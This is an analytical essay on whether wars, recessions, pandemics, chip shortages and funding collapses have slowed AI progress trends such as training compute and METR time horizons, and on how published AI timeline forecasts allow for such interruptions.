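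No system in that table used more compute than a 1960 perceptron, an early neural network, until the pronunciation network of 1987 used about 40 times as much. By 1992 the backgammon program had raised the record another 640 times, so the record doubled about every six months in the middle of an AI winter. It then less than doubled over the rest of the decade. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that AI made no progress during the expert-systems boom and advanced rapidly when the boom collapsed.

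Part of the explanation is that the 2022 dataset includes only systems that learned from data. That excludes the classic expert systems, which followed rules that people had written and whose industry the second AI winter destroyed. Neural networks dominate both lists for these years. Researchers revived them in the 1980s mostly outside the leading AI laboratories, often in psychology or engineering departments, and called the work machine learning or pattern recognition.

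### Where the cost would show

To estimate how much the AI winters slowed progress, a forecaster would need a data series that depends on AI research itself. Conference attendance is one, and it shows a slump and recovery lasting about 25 years. Other options include grants, doctorates and AI companies' sales. But all of these measure effort or enthusiasm, and a field can lose half its people without its progress slowing by half, particularly if those who leave had been working on unproductive methods.

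A better choice would be performance on a fixed task, tested in the same way every year. Speech recognition is a promising candidate, because it kept improving. In 1984 IBM had a system that could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary PCs could produce usable transcripts of continuous speech. IBM did not regard this work as AI, so it was largely unaffected by the damage to AI's reputation during the winter. Haigh thinks the loss of faith in the old methods made room for new ones, including the statistical methods behind these systems.

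Faster hardware also accounts for much of that improvement. To isolate the effect of the winters, a researcher would have to run the methods of 1986, 1993 and 1999 on the same computer and measure how much better the later ones did. Even if this comparison revealed a slowdown, it would not show what the missing researchers would have discovered.

Hard disk prices show the effect of a shock much more clearly. The 2011 Thai floods, which Muehlhauser and Rieber described, damaged disk factories, and the price of storage jumped. It then stayed fairly flat instead of resuming its long fall. If the price would normally have halved every 18 months, every two years without a fall would multiply it by about two and a half relative to its old path.

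Because the date, place and affected product are all known, it is easy to see when the floods' disruption began, but it is harder to say when it ended. Lost factories explain a jump in prices better than a long plateau. The two largest disk makers were also buying rivals at about the same time, which reduced competition, so the floods may have caused only part of the lost progress. Since the cause of a plateau is uncertain even in this case, it is not surprising that nobody can quantify the effect of the AI winters.

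### Outside shocks or stalled progress

The AI winters happened at least in part because funders cut their support after AI failed to do what researchers had promised. That makes them different from a flood that disrupts disk production, which has nothing to do with how well disk engineers do their jobs.

The AI winters had some outside causes. The 1973 restriction on ARPA came from Vietnam-era worry that the military had too much influence over universities, and budget cuts under President Reagan contributed to DARPA's retreat in the 1980s. But AI researchers had also made extravagant promises. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected machines to be able to take over any human job in much less than 25 years. Researchers then discovered that many of their central problems had no known efficient general method of solution, so programs that solved small examples failed on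 larger ones.

The second winter looks even more like a response to failure. At a conference in 1984, at the height of the boom, Drew McDermott of Yale warned that excessive expectations could end in disaster. In his worst case, the military programme would fail, companies would lose interest and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the word AI, all within five years. Most of it came true. The American economy was still growing when the Lisp machine market collapsed, and the next recession began in 1990.

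Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas of uncertain value, earned their pioneers Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science, and reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities. Relational databases succeeded, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the most successful companies in the world. A general shortage of money for new software would have hurt both technologies, so expert systems more likely failed because customers tried them and found them too difficult to maintain.

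Forecasters can count the same failures twice when they discount for another AI winter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that technical progress stalls and AI misses a 2035 deadline, and has already lowered the forecast to reflect that. If half of such stalls would also lead to a collapse in funding, subtracting another 12.5 percentage points for an AI winter would be a mistake, because AI would miss the deadline in those cases anyway and the winter would only lengthen the delay.

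A funding collapse that began outside AI, for example in a banking crisis, could stop AI research that was going well. That risk calls for a separate discount in trend forecasts, but the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s are a poor guide to how large that discount should be.

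## What the trends have been through since 2010

Since 2010, AI has been through a pandemic, a short recession, a chip shortage, a fall in investment and US restrictions on chip exports. None of these clearly slowed the leading AI developers, but the data are so noisy that even a six-month pause would be hard to detect. Developers also now depend far more on AI-specific spending and borrowed money than they did when most of those shocks happened.

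### The pandemic and the chip shortage

The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020, and US unemployment reached nearly 15% that April. AI hiring and private investment in AI still rose that year (Stanford HAI, 2021). Attendance at nine AI conferences almost doubled as most major conferences moved online, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*. Researchers posted 34,736 AI papers on the preprint server arXiv in 2020, more than six times as many as in 2015.

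These figures measure activity, and it takes little effort to watch a conference from home. Training compute is better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, released in late May 2020, and 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. That is a 67-fold rise in under three years, or about 4.5-fold a year. Two record-breaking models released in between, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM, also lie close to Epoch AI's long-run trend.

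The global chip shortage happened in the same years. Carmakers cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, then found that chip makers had no spare capacity when demand for cars came back. Some had to stop production because they lacked very cheap parts. Most of the scarce chips were older types, whereas AI developers train their models on advanced ones. AI chips became scarce too in 2023, because demand had risen sharply. Developers had to wait for them even though supply was growing faster than at any other time in the recent record. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was then growing roughly sixfold a year.

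Whether the pandemic and the shortage seem to have slowed AI depends on which earlier trend a forecaster uses for comparison. Up to June 2020, training compute had grown 6.9-fold a year for frontier models, which Epoch AI defines as those in the top ten for training compute when they came out. At that rate, the largest model of March 2023 would have used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over three times as much as GPT-4, so developers were about seven months behind the trend. But compute for all notable models, a broader group that includes highly cited and widely used ones, had grown only 3.2-fold a year, and GPT-4 was ten months ahead of that trend.

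### The fall in investment in 2022

Private investment in AI fell in 2022 for the first time in a decade, by 26.7% to $91.9 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index* (2023). The number of funding deals and newly funded AI companies also fell. Investment fell more steeply in the two leading countries, by 35.5% in the United States and 41.3% in China, according to Computing's *AI investment falls for first time in a decade* (2023).

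The cause probably lay outside AI. Ray Perrault, co-director of the AI Index's steering committee, told IEEE Spectrum (2023) that private investment in start-ups of all kinds had dropped that year. So this was a small example of funding drying up while research is going well, a danger we can't learn much about from the AI winters.

The 2022 fall in AI investment was a mild interruption, though. Investment was still 18 times its 2013 level, and the largest training runs cost very little compared with the total. The AI company Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's page of recent findings. That is less than 0.5% of private investment in AI in 2022. Google could pay for its models out of advertising revenue, and Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. The fall affected small start-ups more, and they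 were not the companies setting records for training compute.

The compute data are too imprecise to show whether the fall did any harm. Epoch AI estimated that compute grew 4.4-fold a year between February 2022 and May 2024, almost the same rate as before, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. That range includes both a severe slowdown and a very large acceleration.

### Export controls

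In October 2022, the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, designed slower versions for Chinese customers that stayed within the limits. A year later, the government tightened the rules to cover those too. Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route. Data centres now need licences for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to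 double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas access completely.

The earlier controls did not leave China far behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's best model trailed the best closed models on public sale by about three months. This gap is a poor measure of the harm the controls did, since nobody knows how far along Moonshot would be with unlimited chips, and the overseas data centres reduced the controls' effect.

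The export controls hardly count as an interruption to the worldwide trend. American companies train the largest models, and while demand for chips exceeds supply, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to another buyer. A blockade of Taiwan would prevent most of these chips from being made, and the data since 2010 include no comparable interruption.

### How fast training compute has grown

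The trend that continued through these events is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI studied models released between 2010 and May 2024 and recommends summarising recent growth in training compute as four- to fivefold a year. Over the whole period, compute grew 4.1-fold a year for notable models and 5.3-fold for frontier models. For the largest models at each company, it grew about fivefold a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and sevenfold at Meta.

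Growth in the training compute of frontier models seems to have slowed around 2018. Epoch AI's preferred estimate of growth since then is 4.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 3.6 to 4.9. This estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that DeepMind trained mostly on simulated games. Both used so much compute for their time that including them raises the estimate for growth before 2018 and lowers the later one to 3.3-fold a year.

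Including or excluding those two Go programs changes the forecast date for a thousandfold increase in training compute by about a year. The increase would take 4.8 years at 4.2-fold growth a year, and 5.8 years at 3.3-fold. Many discounts for interruptions are about as large as that difference.

No recession, pandemic or major war explains the slowdown. Epoch AI suggests that early deep-learning researchers had been using far less compute than they could get, so they could scale up quickly until around 10²² FLOP, when they needed large dedicated clusters of chips. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. If the explanation is right, the fast growth before 2018 was a one-off, and a line fitted from 2010 is too steep for reasons unrelated to interruptions.

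Growth among the ten largest language models slowed to fivefold a year around mid-2020, just as the COVID-19 pandemic took hold. Language models had started from a low base and grew unusually fast until about the time of GPT-3, when they caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind. They could hardly have kept up that pace afterwards, even without a pandemic. The date of the slowdown is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from April 2019 to December 2021.

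More recent data don't show a lasting loss. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the computing a dollar buys has risen only about 50% a year since 2023.

### Time horizons through the pandemic

METR's time horizons measure what AI systems can do, so they might reveal an interruption that the compute figures miss. The series starts in 2019 and covers the pandemic, but METR (2026) includes only three models from before 2023. The table uses METR's original measurements as listed on the web page *AI Doubling Rate*. The last column shows the doubling time implied by each model and the one above it.

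| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | 248 days |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36.3 seconds | 323 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 115 days |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 362 days |
| GPT-4 Turbo, updated | April 2024 | 6.6 minutes | No growth |

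At first sight, this looks like an interruption followed by a recovery. Progress was slow between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, when the pandemic was at its worst. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, GPT-3.5's time horizon should have been about 2.5 times as long as it was, so the model was about eight months behind the trend. GPT-4 then landed almost exactly on the trend line.

However, the recovery depends on how GPT-4 is measured. When METR re-estimated its time horizons in January 2026 with more tasks, GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, which left it still about four months behind the line from GPT-3. A change in the test can therefore change whether the losses of the pandemic years look temporary or lasting. Both readings also assume that the pandemic contributed to the pattern, which could instead come from OpenAI's choices about which models to release and when.

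The lull after GPT-4 is a reason not to read too much into the earlier one. On trend, the time horizon would have doubled twice in the 13 months to April 2024. The best model in the table had improved on GPT-4 by only about 60%, which again left it a factor of 2.5 below the trend. The supply of AI chips was growing at its fastest during this time. The 2022 fall in investment might conceivably have contributed, but the companies that made these models were not short of money. A simpler explanation is that developers needed time to build the next generation of models.

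Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason for caution. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he estimated how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. Between about two and 30 minutes, they hardly become harder. A model can therefore raise its time horizon from three minutes to 30 with a much smaller gain in ability than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's jump from under a minute to several minutes took it into this range. The scale may explain part of the apparent recovery, and it also makes small differences between the later models hard to interpret.

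### Would a six-month pause be visible?

Suppose all progress had stopped for six months at some point since 2010 and then resumed at the old rate. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, every later model would use less than it otherwise would have, by a factor of

4.5^(6/12) ≈ 2.1

Time horizons that double every seven months would be shorter by a factor of

2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8

These losses are real, and anyone comparing two otherwise identical worlds would notice them. In the actual data, they can be detected only if they are large enough to distinguish from the scatter.

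Epoch AI's tests of its own fits show how large the scatter around its trend lines is. Epoch AI does not state the units of its errors, but they match its confidence intervals only if they are in orders of magnitude. In those units, the typical error for a notable model is 1.8, a factor of about 64. For frontier models, excluding the AlphaGo systems, it is about 0.7, a factor of five. The pause would lower each model by 0.33 orders of magnitude, less than half the typical error even for the frontier group.

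Averaging over many models helps, but a forecaster has to estimate the drop and the slope of the line from the same data. For evenly spaced models with a drop halfway through the window, the standard error of the drop is

4 × typical error ÷ √(number of models)

Epoch AI's fit statistics imply about 95 frontier models, which makes the standard error about 0.29 orders of magnitude. The effect of the six-month pause is only slightly larger than that. A pause would have to last about 11 months for its effect to reach the usual minimum of two standard errors. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the forecaster knows when the pause happened and that every developer stopped at the same moment. If training had halted for the two months of the 2020 recession, later models would be lower by a factor of 1.3, which is too small a drop to detect.

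The METR series has less scatter and far fewer models. The two lulls in the table each took the time horizon further below trend than a six-month pause would, and at least one of them had no obvious outside cause. A pause would also be hard to detect in the fitted doubling time. Six months is about 7% of the period from GPT-2 to late 2025, so removing the pause would shorten a doubling time of 196 days to about 182. Both values fall within METR's original 95% interval of 162 to 223 days.

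A measurement error that affects all models equally shifts the whole trend line up or down but does not hide a pause in it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. Systematic errors in those times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Errors that affect some models more than others could distort the trend. For example, if METR recruited more skilled people for its harder tasks, it would understate how long those tasks take and therefore understate recent progress. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

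A pause today would put time horizons further below the trend than an earlier pause of the same length, because they have been growing faster. At METR's doubling times for models since 2023 and since 2024, a six-month pause would put them below the trend by a factor of 2.6 or 4.1, respectively. That would make a pause easier to detect, but the measurements have also become less precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. On the 196-day trend, time horizons take almost two years to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top.

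Time-horizon estimates now also depend more on choices in the analysis. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explained that correcting one mistake had cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and those for older models by less. A 20% cut equals about two months of progress at the long-run rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update for late 2026, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

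An acceleration can also hide a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR investigation that found capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. METR's range is 1.3 to three times as fast, and it attributes most of the change to AI doing AI research. If a six-month pause had come just before such a doubling, progress would have returned to the old trend line within six months of resuming. A forecaster would see no loss, even though AI would still be well behind where it would have been without the pause.

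A slowdown caused by ordinary business can also look like an interruption. Epoch AI found that the computing power a dollar buys barely improved from 2023 until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. If a recession had begun in early 2023, people would probably have blamed it for the slow progress.

So the smooth trends rule out an industry-wide halt of a year or more, unless the lost progress was later made up. COVID-19 or the chip shortage may still have had some effect, but forecasters have no good reason to assume that the trend lines already include a large allowance for interruptions. In the earlier formula for the corrected average, *w* is the share of progress lost within the window. The data are consistent with a *w* of zero or one equivalent to several months of progress.

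### A more exposed industry

Even if AI did pass through these years unharmed, the industry was much smaller then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, over 90 times what it spent in 2023 and more than two-fifths of all private investment in AI in 2022, which is too much for investors to overlook during a slump.

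Epoch AI reports that industry-wide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If it fell by 26.7%, as private investment in AI did in 2022, the drop would be about twice all private investment in AI in 2021.

The leading developers have also been growing faster than the industry that supplies them, which is possible because others still own or use most AI computing power. As the developers' share rises, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute slowed from fivefold growth to that rate, a thousandfold increase would take 7.5 years instead of 4.3. This slowdown could happen without an interruption, but a forecaster who saw it begin during a recession might well attribute it to one.

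Debt is a newer source of risk. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the investor's chips. If the developer runs into trouble, the chip maker loses both a customer and the value of its investment. The Bank also thought share prices still looked high by some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI earning the profits investors expect.

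Companies have committed to years of future spending. Fortune (November 2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, reported that Anthropic's securities filing listed about $895 billion in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Whether Anthropic can afford them depends on whether its revenue keeps growing. Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter. If it kept growing at that rate, the commitments would equal less than two years of revenue, but if it stopped growing, they would equal 13 years of revenue.

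Such commitments probably make small interruptions rarer. A developer that has signed a contract for a data centre will usually go ahead in a mild recession, because it has to pay anyway. In a deep recession, it may be unable to pay, and its suppliers and lenders then share the loss. The trend could therefore look steadier than before until a much bigger break, making the calm record especially misleading.

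Chip progress has also lost the protection it had during the AI winters, when most demand for chips came from outside AI. In Nvidia's 2020 financial year, about half of its revenue still came from chips for video games. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, data centres supplied about 93% of its $115.8 billion in revenue (Xinhua, November 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). A collapse in AI spending would now reduce Nvidia's research budget and so slow the growth in computing per dollar.

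### Why the trend may be harder to stop

A good reply to all this is that AI now has paying customers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year to $17 billion, comfortably more than the company spent on computing. The makers of expert systems never had anything like this. If investors stopped lending tomorrow, Anthropic could probably keep running most of its existing chips.

But Anthropic couldn't keep increasing its computing budget fourfold a year. It made an operating loss even in that quarter, and a recession would reduce its customers' budgets as well as its own. Revenue does much more to maintain spending than to keep it growing, and forecasters extrapolate the growth. The chips would survive a crash, as fibre-optic cables survived the dot-com bust, when internet traffic kept growing even though many of the companies that had laid the cables went bankrupt. But AI chips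 go out of date faster than cables, so cheap leftover chips would sustain progress for a few years at most.

Competition also makes a voluntary pause or a loss of interest less likely than it was in 1974 or 1987. A developer that paused alone would lose customers to its rivals, and neither the American nor the Chinese government wants to fall behind the other. Competition does less to secure the supply of chips, because the rivalry between the two countries led to the export controls and is one of the main reasons to fear a war over Taiwan.

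Government money is the remaining support, and so far it is modest. The European Union plans seven large AI computing centres for about €30 billion, according to *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (Xinhua, November 2026). That is a few per cent of what companies worldwide spend on AI in a year. Governments can provide much more in an emergency, as the US Congress did when it approved $700 billion to rescue the financial system in 2008. A rescue on that scale could keep a bankrupt developer's data centres running. It would help far less if Taiwan's chip factories were lost, because replacing them would take years however much governments spent.

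## How published AI forecasts have handled interruptions

Most published AI forecasts don't explicitly allow for wars, recessions or pandemics. Several fall below the trends they extend, but usually because the forecasters expect spending on AI to reach a limit or suspect mistakes in their own models. Before lowering someone else's forecast to account for interruptions, a reader needs to know what period the forecaster's data covers, which interruptions happened in that period, and what the forecaster has already subtracted.

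The table covers Cotra's 2020 report, Epoch AI's 2022 projection of training compute, a 2022 forecasting tournament, the essay by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, a 2023 estimate by the researcher Erich Grunewald, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI could replace a company's programmers and researchers.

| Forecast | Window | Interruptions in the window | Subtracted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
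| Cotra's report (2020) | Separate forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithms | Depends on the input | No separate term for shocks |
| Compute projection (2022) | 2010–2022, blended with 1952–2010 | COVID-19 in the first period, AI winters and ten US recessions in the second | Nothing for shocks, but growth slows as spending nears its limit |
| Tournament inputs (2022) | Forecasters' judgement | Some forecasters cited COVID-19 and geopolitical risk | Nothing |
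| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) | Hardware trends from 2006 and 2020 | Financial crisis, COVID-19, chip shortage | 40% for war, pandemics and depressions |
| Grunewald (2023) | No fitted trend | – | Nothing, but gives a 5% chance of an AI winter by 2030 |
| Automated-coder forecast (December 2025) | Models since 2019, with more weight on recent ones | COVID-19 | About a year and a half, mainly for model errors and limited data |
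| Automated-coder and AI-researcher forecasts (August and November 2026) | As little as seven months | No recession or pandemic | Nothing for shocks, and the forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown |

### Growth that slows as budgets reach their limit

Epoch AI's projection has the longest window in the table. It starts with the fast growth in training compute seen since 2010 and moves gradually towards the slower growth seen from 1952 to 2010. Epoch AI calls the date of this change the reversion date.

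Epoch AI chose that date by estimating how long training budgets could keep growing faster than the economy. The estimate depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper, because a price drop lets a developer train larger models on the same budget. In the "bearish" scenario, the cost of computing takes 12 years to fall tenfold, and training compute can keep doubling every six months for about eight more years. In the middle scenario, costs fall tenfold in seven years and specialised chips add about three years, so the fast growth lasts about 12 years. In the "bullish" scenario, costs fall tenfold in four years and specialised chips add about six years, so the fast growth lasts about 18 years. Epoch AI gave the scenarios weights of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, which were its best guesses. The weighted average is a little over nine years of fast growth, until about 2031.

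The projection blends the two growth rates using a weight, *w*, that falls over time:

growth rate = (fast rate)^*w* × (slow rate)^(1 − *w*)

*w* = exp(−(*t* − 2022)² ÷ [2(*R* − 2022)²])

Here *t* is the year and *R* is the reversion date. In 2022 *w* is one, so compute doubles every six months. Epoch AI describes *w* as one half at the reversion date, but the formula gives 0.61, which makes the doubling time about ten months. If *R* is 2030, *w* doesn't reach one half until 17 months after that date. The discrepancy is small compared with the projection's other uncertainties, though some forecasters argue over discounts of 17 months or less.

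Compute grew slowly before 2010 because budgets barely contributed to its growth, so the slow trend is not an allowance for interruptions, even though it covers both AI winters and ten US recessions. Epoch AI also considered its estimate of the earlier growth rate too uncertain to use alone, so it averaged that rate with an assumed 20-month doubling time based on Moore's law rather than on the record of AI systems.

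The error range on Epoch AI's projection doesn't account for shocks. Epoch AI simulated 10,000 paths, each with a random reversion date and growth rates fitted to a random resample of its data. The range therefore reflects scatter in the data and uncertainty about how long budgets can grow. None of the paths includes a war that stops chip production for three years, so lowering the projection to account for such a war would not count it twice.

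Epoch AI warned that Moore's law might break down, which would slow later growth even further. So far, its projection has been too low. It projected that the largest training run in 2025 would use 10^25.9 FLOP, or about 8 × 10²⁵, with a range from 10^25.3 to 10^26.1. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is six times the central projection and more than three times the top of the range. Even if the projection refers to the start of 2025 and the range is doubled to account for growth by July, Grok 4 would still be above it.

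A forecaster in 2022 who had also subtracted a year for interruptions would have missed by more. The discount could still have been reasonable, because a discount for a 20% risk should look too pessimistic four times out of five. The case also shows that the ordinary trend can be wrong by more than a year even without an interruption.

Epoch AI's projection replaced one part of Cotra's report, the forecast of how much computing developers could afford. Cotra had built that forecast from separate estimates of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. Cotra did not separately estimate the effects of wars, recessions or pandemics, so these could delay Cotra's date only by slowing one of those three trends. Spending on the largest training run follows a smooth path, starting at $1 billion in 2025 and doubling every two years until it reaches a ceiling of 1% of US output. Like Epoch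 AI's reversion date, that ceiling reflects a limit on what people can afford in normal times.

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model estimated the compute requirement in the same way but also modelled AI speeding up AI research. It originally gave 2040 for human-level AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), newer data moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because both compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected. This correction of roughly ten years is larger than most derailment discounts.

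### Shocks already in the inputs

A forecast can allow for interruptions without subtracting anything for them in its final step. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) and subject experts predicted hardware costs and spending on AI, among many other things. Some cited COVID-19 and geopolitical risk when explaining their estimates.

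*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports the results of putting the tournament's answers into Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. The model uses estimates of compute growth and algorithmic progress to calculate the chance that transformative AI arrives by a given year. Epoch AI's default inputs extrapolate historical trends and give a median arrival year of 2036, which Epoch AI says is not its authors' overall view. The superforecasters' inputs gave a 53% chance by 2070, and the experts' gave 65%.

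Whether a further discount would count the same shocks twice depends on how the forecasters expressed their worries. Suppose one of them expects a certain amount of computing to cost $100 million in 2030 if all goes well, and $300 million if there is a war over Taiwan, to which the forecaster gives a 20% chance. There are at least three ways to report this:

- The average is $140 million. A model using this figure adds part of the cost of a war to every simulated future, so a separate discount for the war would double count it.
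- The median is $100 million. It leaves out the effect of the war completely, and a separate discount is correct.
- The full distribution gives a cost of $300 million in a fifth of the simulations. The model then already treats the war as it should, at least for its effect on prices, and needs no further discount for that effect.

Someone who sees only the model's final probability can't tell these cases apart. Forecasters could avoid the confusion by estimating costs assuming no war, then giving the chance of a war and its effect separately.

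When the tournament's organisers asked directly about transformative AI by 2070, superforecasters gave it a 3.75% chance and experts 16%, both far lower than the model's estimates. Interruptions alone are unlikely to explain the gap. To lower the estimate from 53% to 3.75%, they would have to prevent transformative AI in 93% of the futures where it would otherwise arrive, and even the experts' gap would require 75%. More likely, the forecasters doubted that enough compute would produce transformative AI, or hadn't worked out what their own estimates of costs and spending implied.

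### Allowances for a faulty model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast extends METR's time-horizon trend, then adjusts it for two opposing effects. The forecasters expected shortages of chips, investment, skilled staff and energy to slow the growth of inputs to AI research, and AI's contributions to that research to speed up progress. Like Epoch AI's reversion date, the shortages make growth fade without any particular shock.

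The model's median date for its main milestone, the automated coder, was late 2030 with the values that the forecaster Eli Lifland chose. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. (A later update gives this adjusted median as early 2032.) Lifland was cautious partly because the group's previous model had given December 2028 for a somewhat more capable system, while Lifland had said 2030 and, by the end of 2025, thought that date looked closer to the truth.

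Lifland also moved the 90th percentile, the date by which the forecast gives a 90% chance of an automated coder, from 2062 to 2085. That is a shift of 23 years, while the median moved by only a year and a half. Allowing for a rare disaster should similarly move the 90th percentile much more than the median, though disasters were not among the main reasons Lifland gave for the change.

An allowance for unknown errors is hard to check for double counting, because nobody can list what it includes. The AI Futures Project's supplementary materials implied that its forecasts also allowed for slowdowns from non-technical causes such as government intervention. In August 2026, the project admitted that its forecasters "hadn't thought much about this" and that some had explicitly assumed there would be no such slowdowns. Anyone who trusted the supplement would not have discounted the forecasts for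 regulation, believing that the forecasters had already done so.

Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, reasoned about this better in the August update. Halstead considered whether AI systems' poor judgement and imperfect alignment (how well their behaviour matches what developers intend) might delay the automated coder. Halstead thought these problems "should already be priced into the uplift trend", because they had already made AI less useful to programmers. But if they were harder to fix than AI's other weaknesses, they would increasingly hold back progress and the trend would slow. By the same reasoning, a forecaster should lower a forecast to account for export controls or high energy prices only if they are going to get worse.

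Halstead still lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The reductions accounted for several factors outside the model, including unknown ones, but Halstead didn't break them down by factor.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

After finding the confusion in its earlier forecasts, the AI Futures Project decided to forecast only what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible. It thought this would be more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. Because the forecast explicitly leaves out deliberate slowdowns, it is much easier to avoid counting them twice.

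In 2026, the project also switched to different evidence and much shorter windows. In April, Lifland's median for the automated coder moved to mid-2030, partly because new models had stayed on the faster time-horizon trend that began in 2024. Lifland's estimate of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 to 4.5 months.

The August update added a method based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI's help. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, put uplift at 2, took 20 as the level for an automated coder, and assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. Uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity has to grow from 1 to 19:

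5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The growth rate came partly from surveys at Anthropic, where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and partly from other researchers' more cautious impressions. Those seven months contained no recession, pandemic or great-power war, so adding a discount for such events would not double count them. The seven months are also almost useless for estimating the risk, because a calm period that short rules out, at 95% confidence, only interruptions that happen more than about five times a year.

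In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term describes the point at which a company would rather rely on AI systems alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

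A forecast this short needs only a small discount for external shocks, about 3% by the end of 2027 using the factors from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. A deliberate slowdown is a bigger concern. Lifland and colleagues stated that their forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also called for a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Three weeks later, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next leading model by six weeks, to January. It also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026). Six weeks is probably too short to count as substantial, but two waits of 90 days would count, since together they would take up almost half the time between the November forecast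 and the end of 2027.

To turn a forecast like this into an overall probability, a reader needs to consider both possible worlds:

chance by the date = chance of no slowdown × chance by the date without one + chance of a slowdown × chance by the date despite one

Suppose AI has a 60% chance of reaching a milestone by a given date without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is 75% × 60% + 25% × 20%, or 50%. Multiplying 60% by 75% gives 45%, which is too low because it assumes AI would always miss the date if a slowdown happened.

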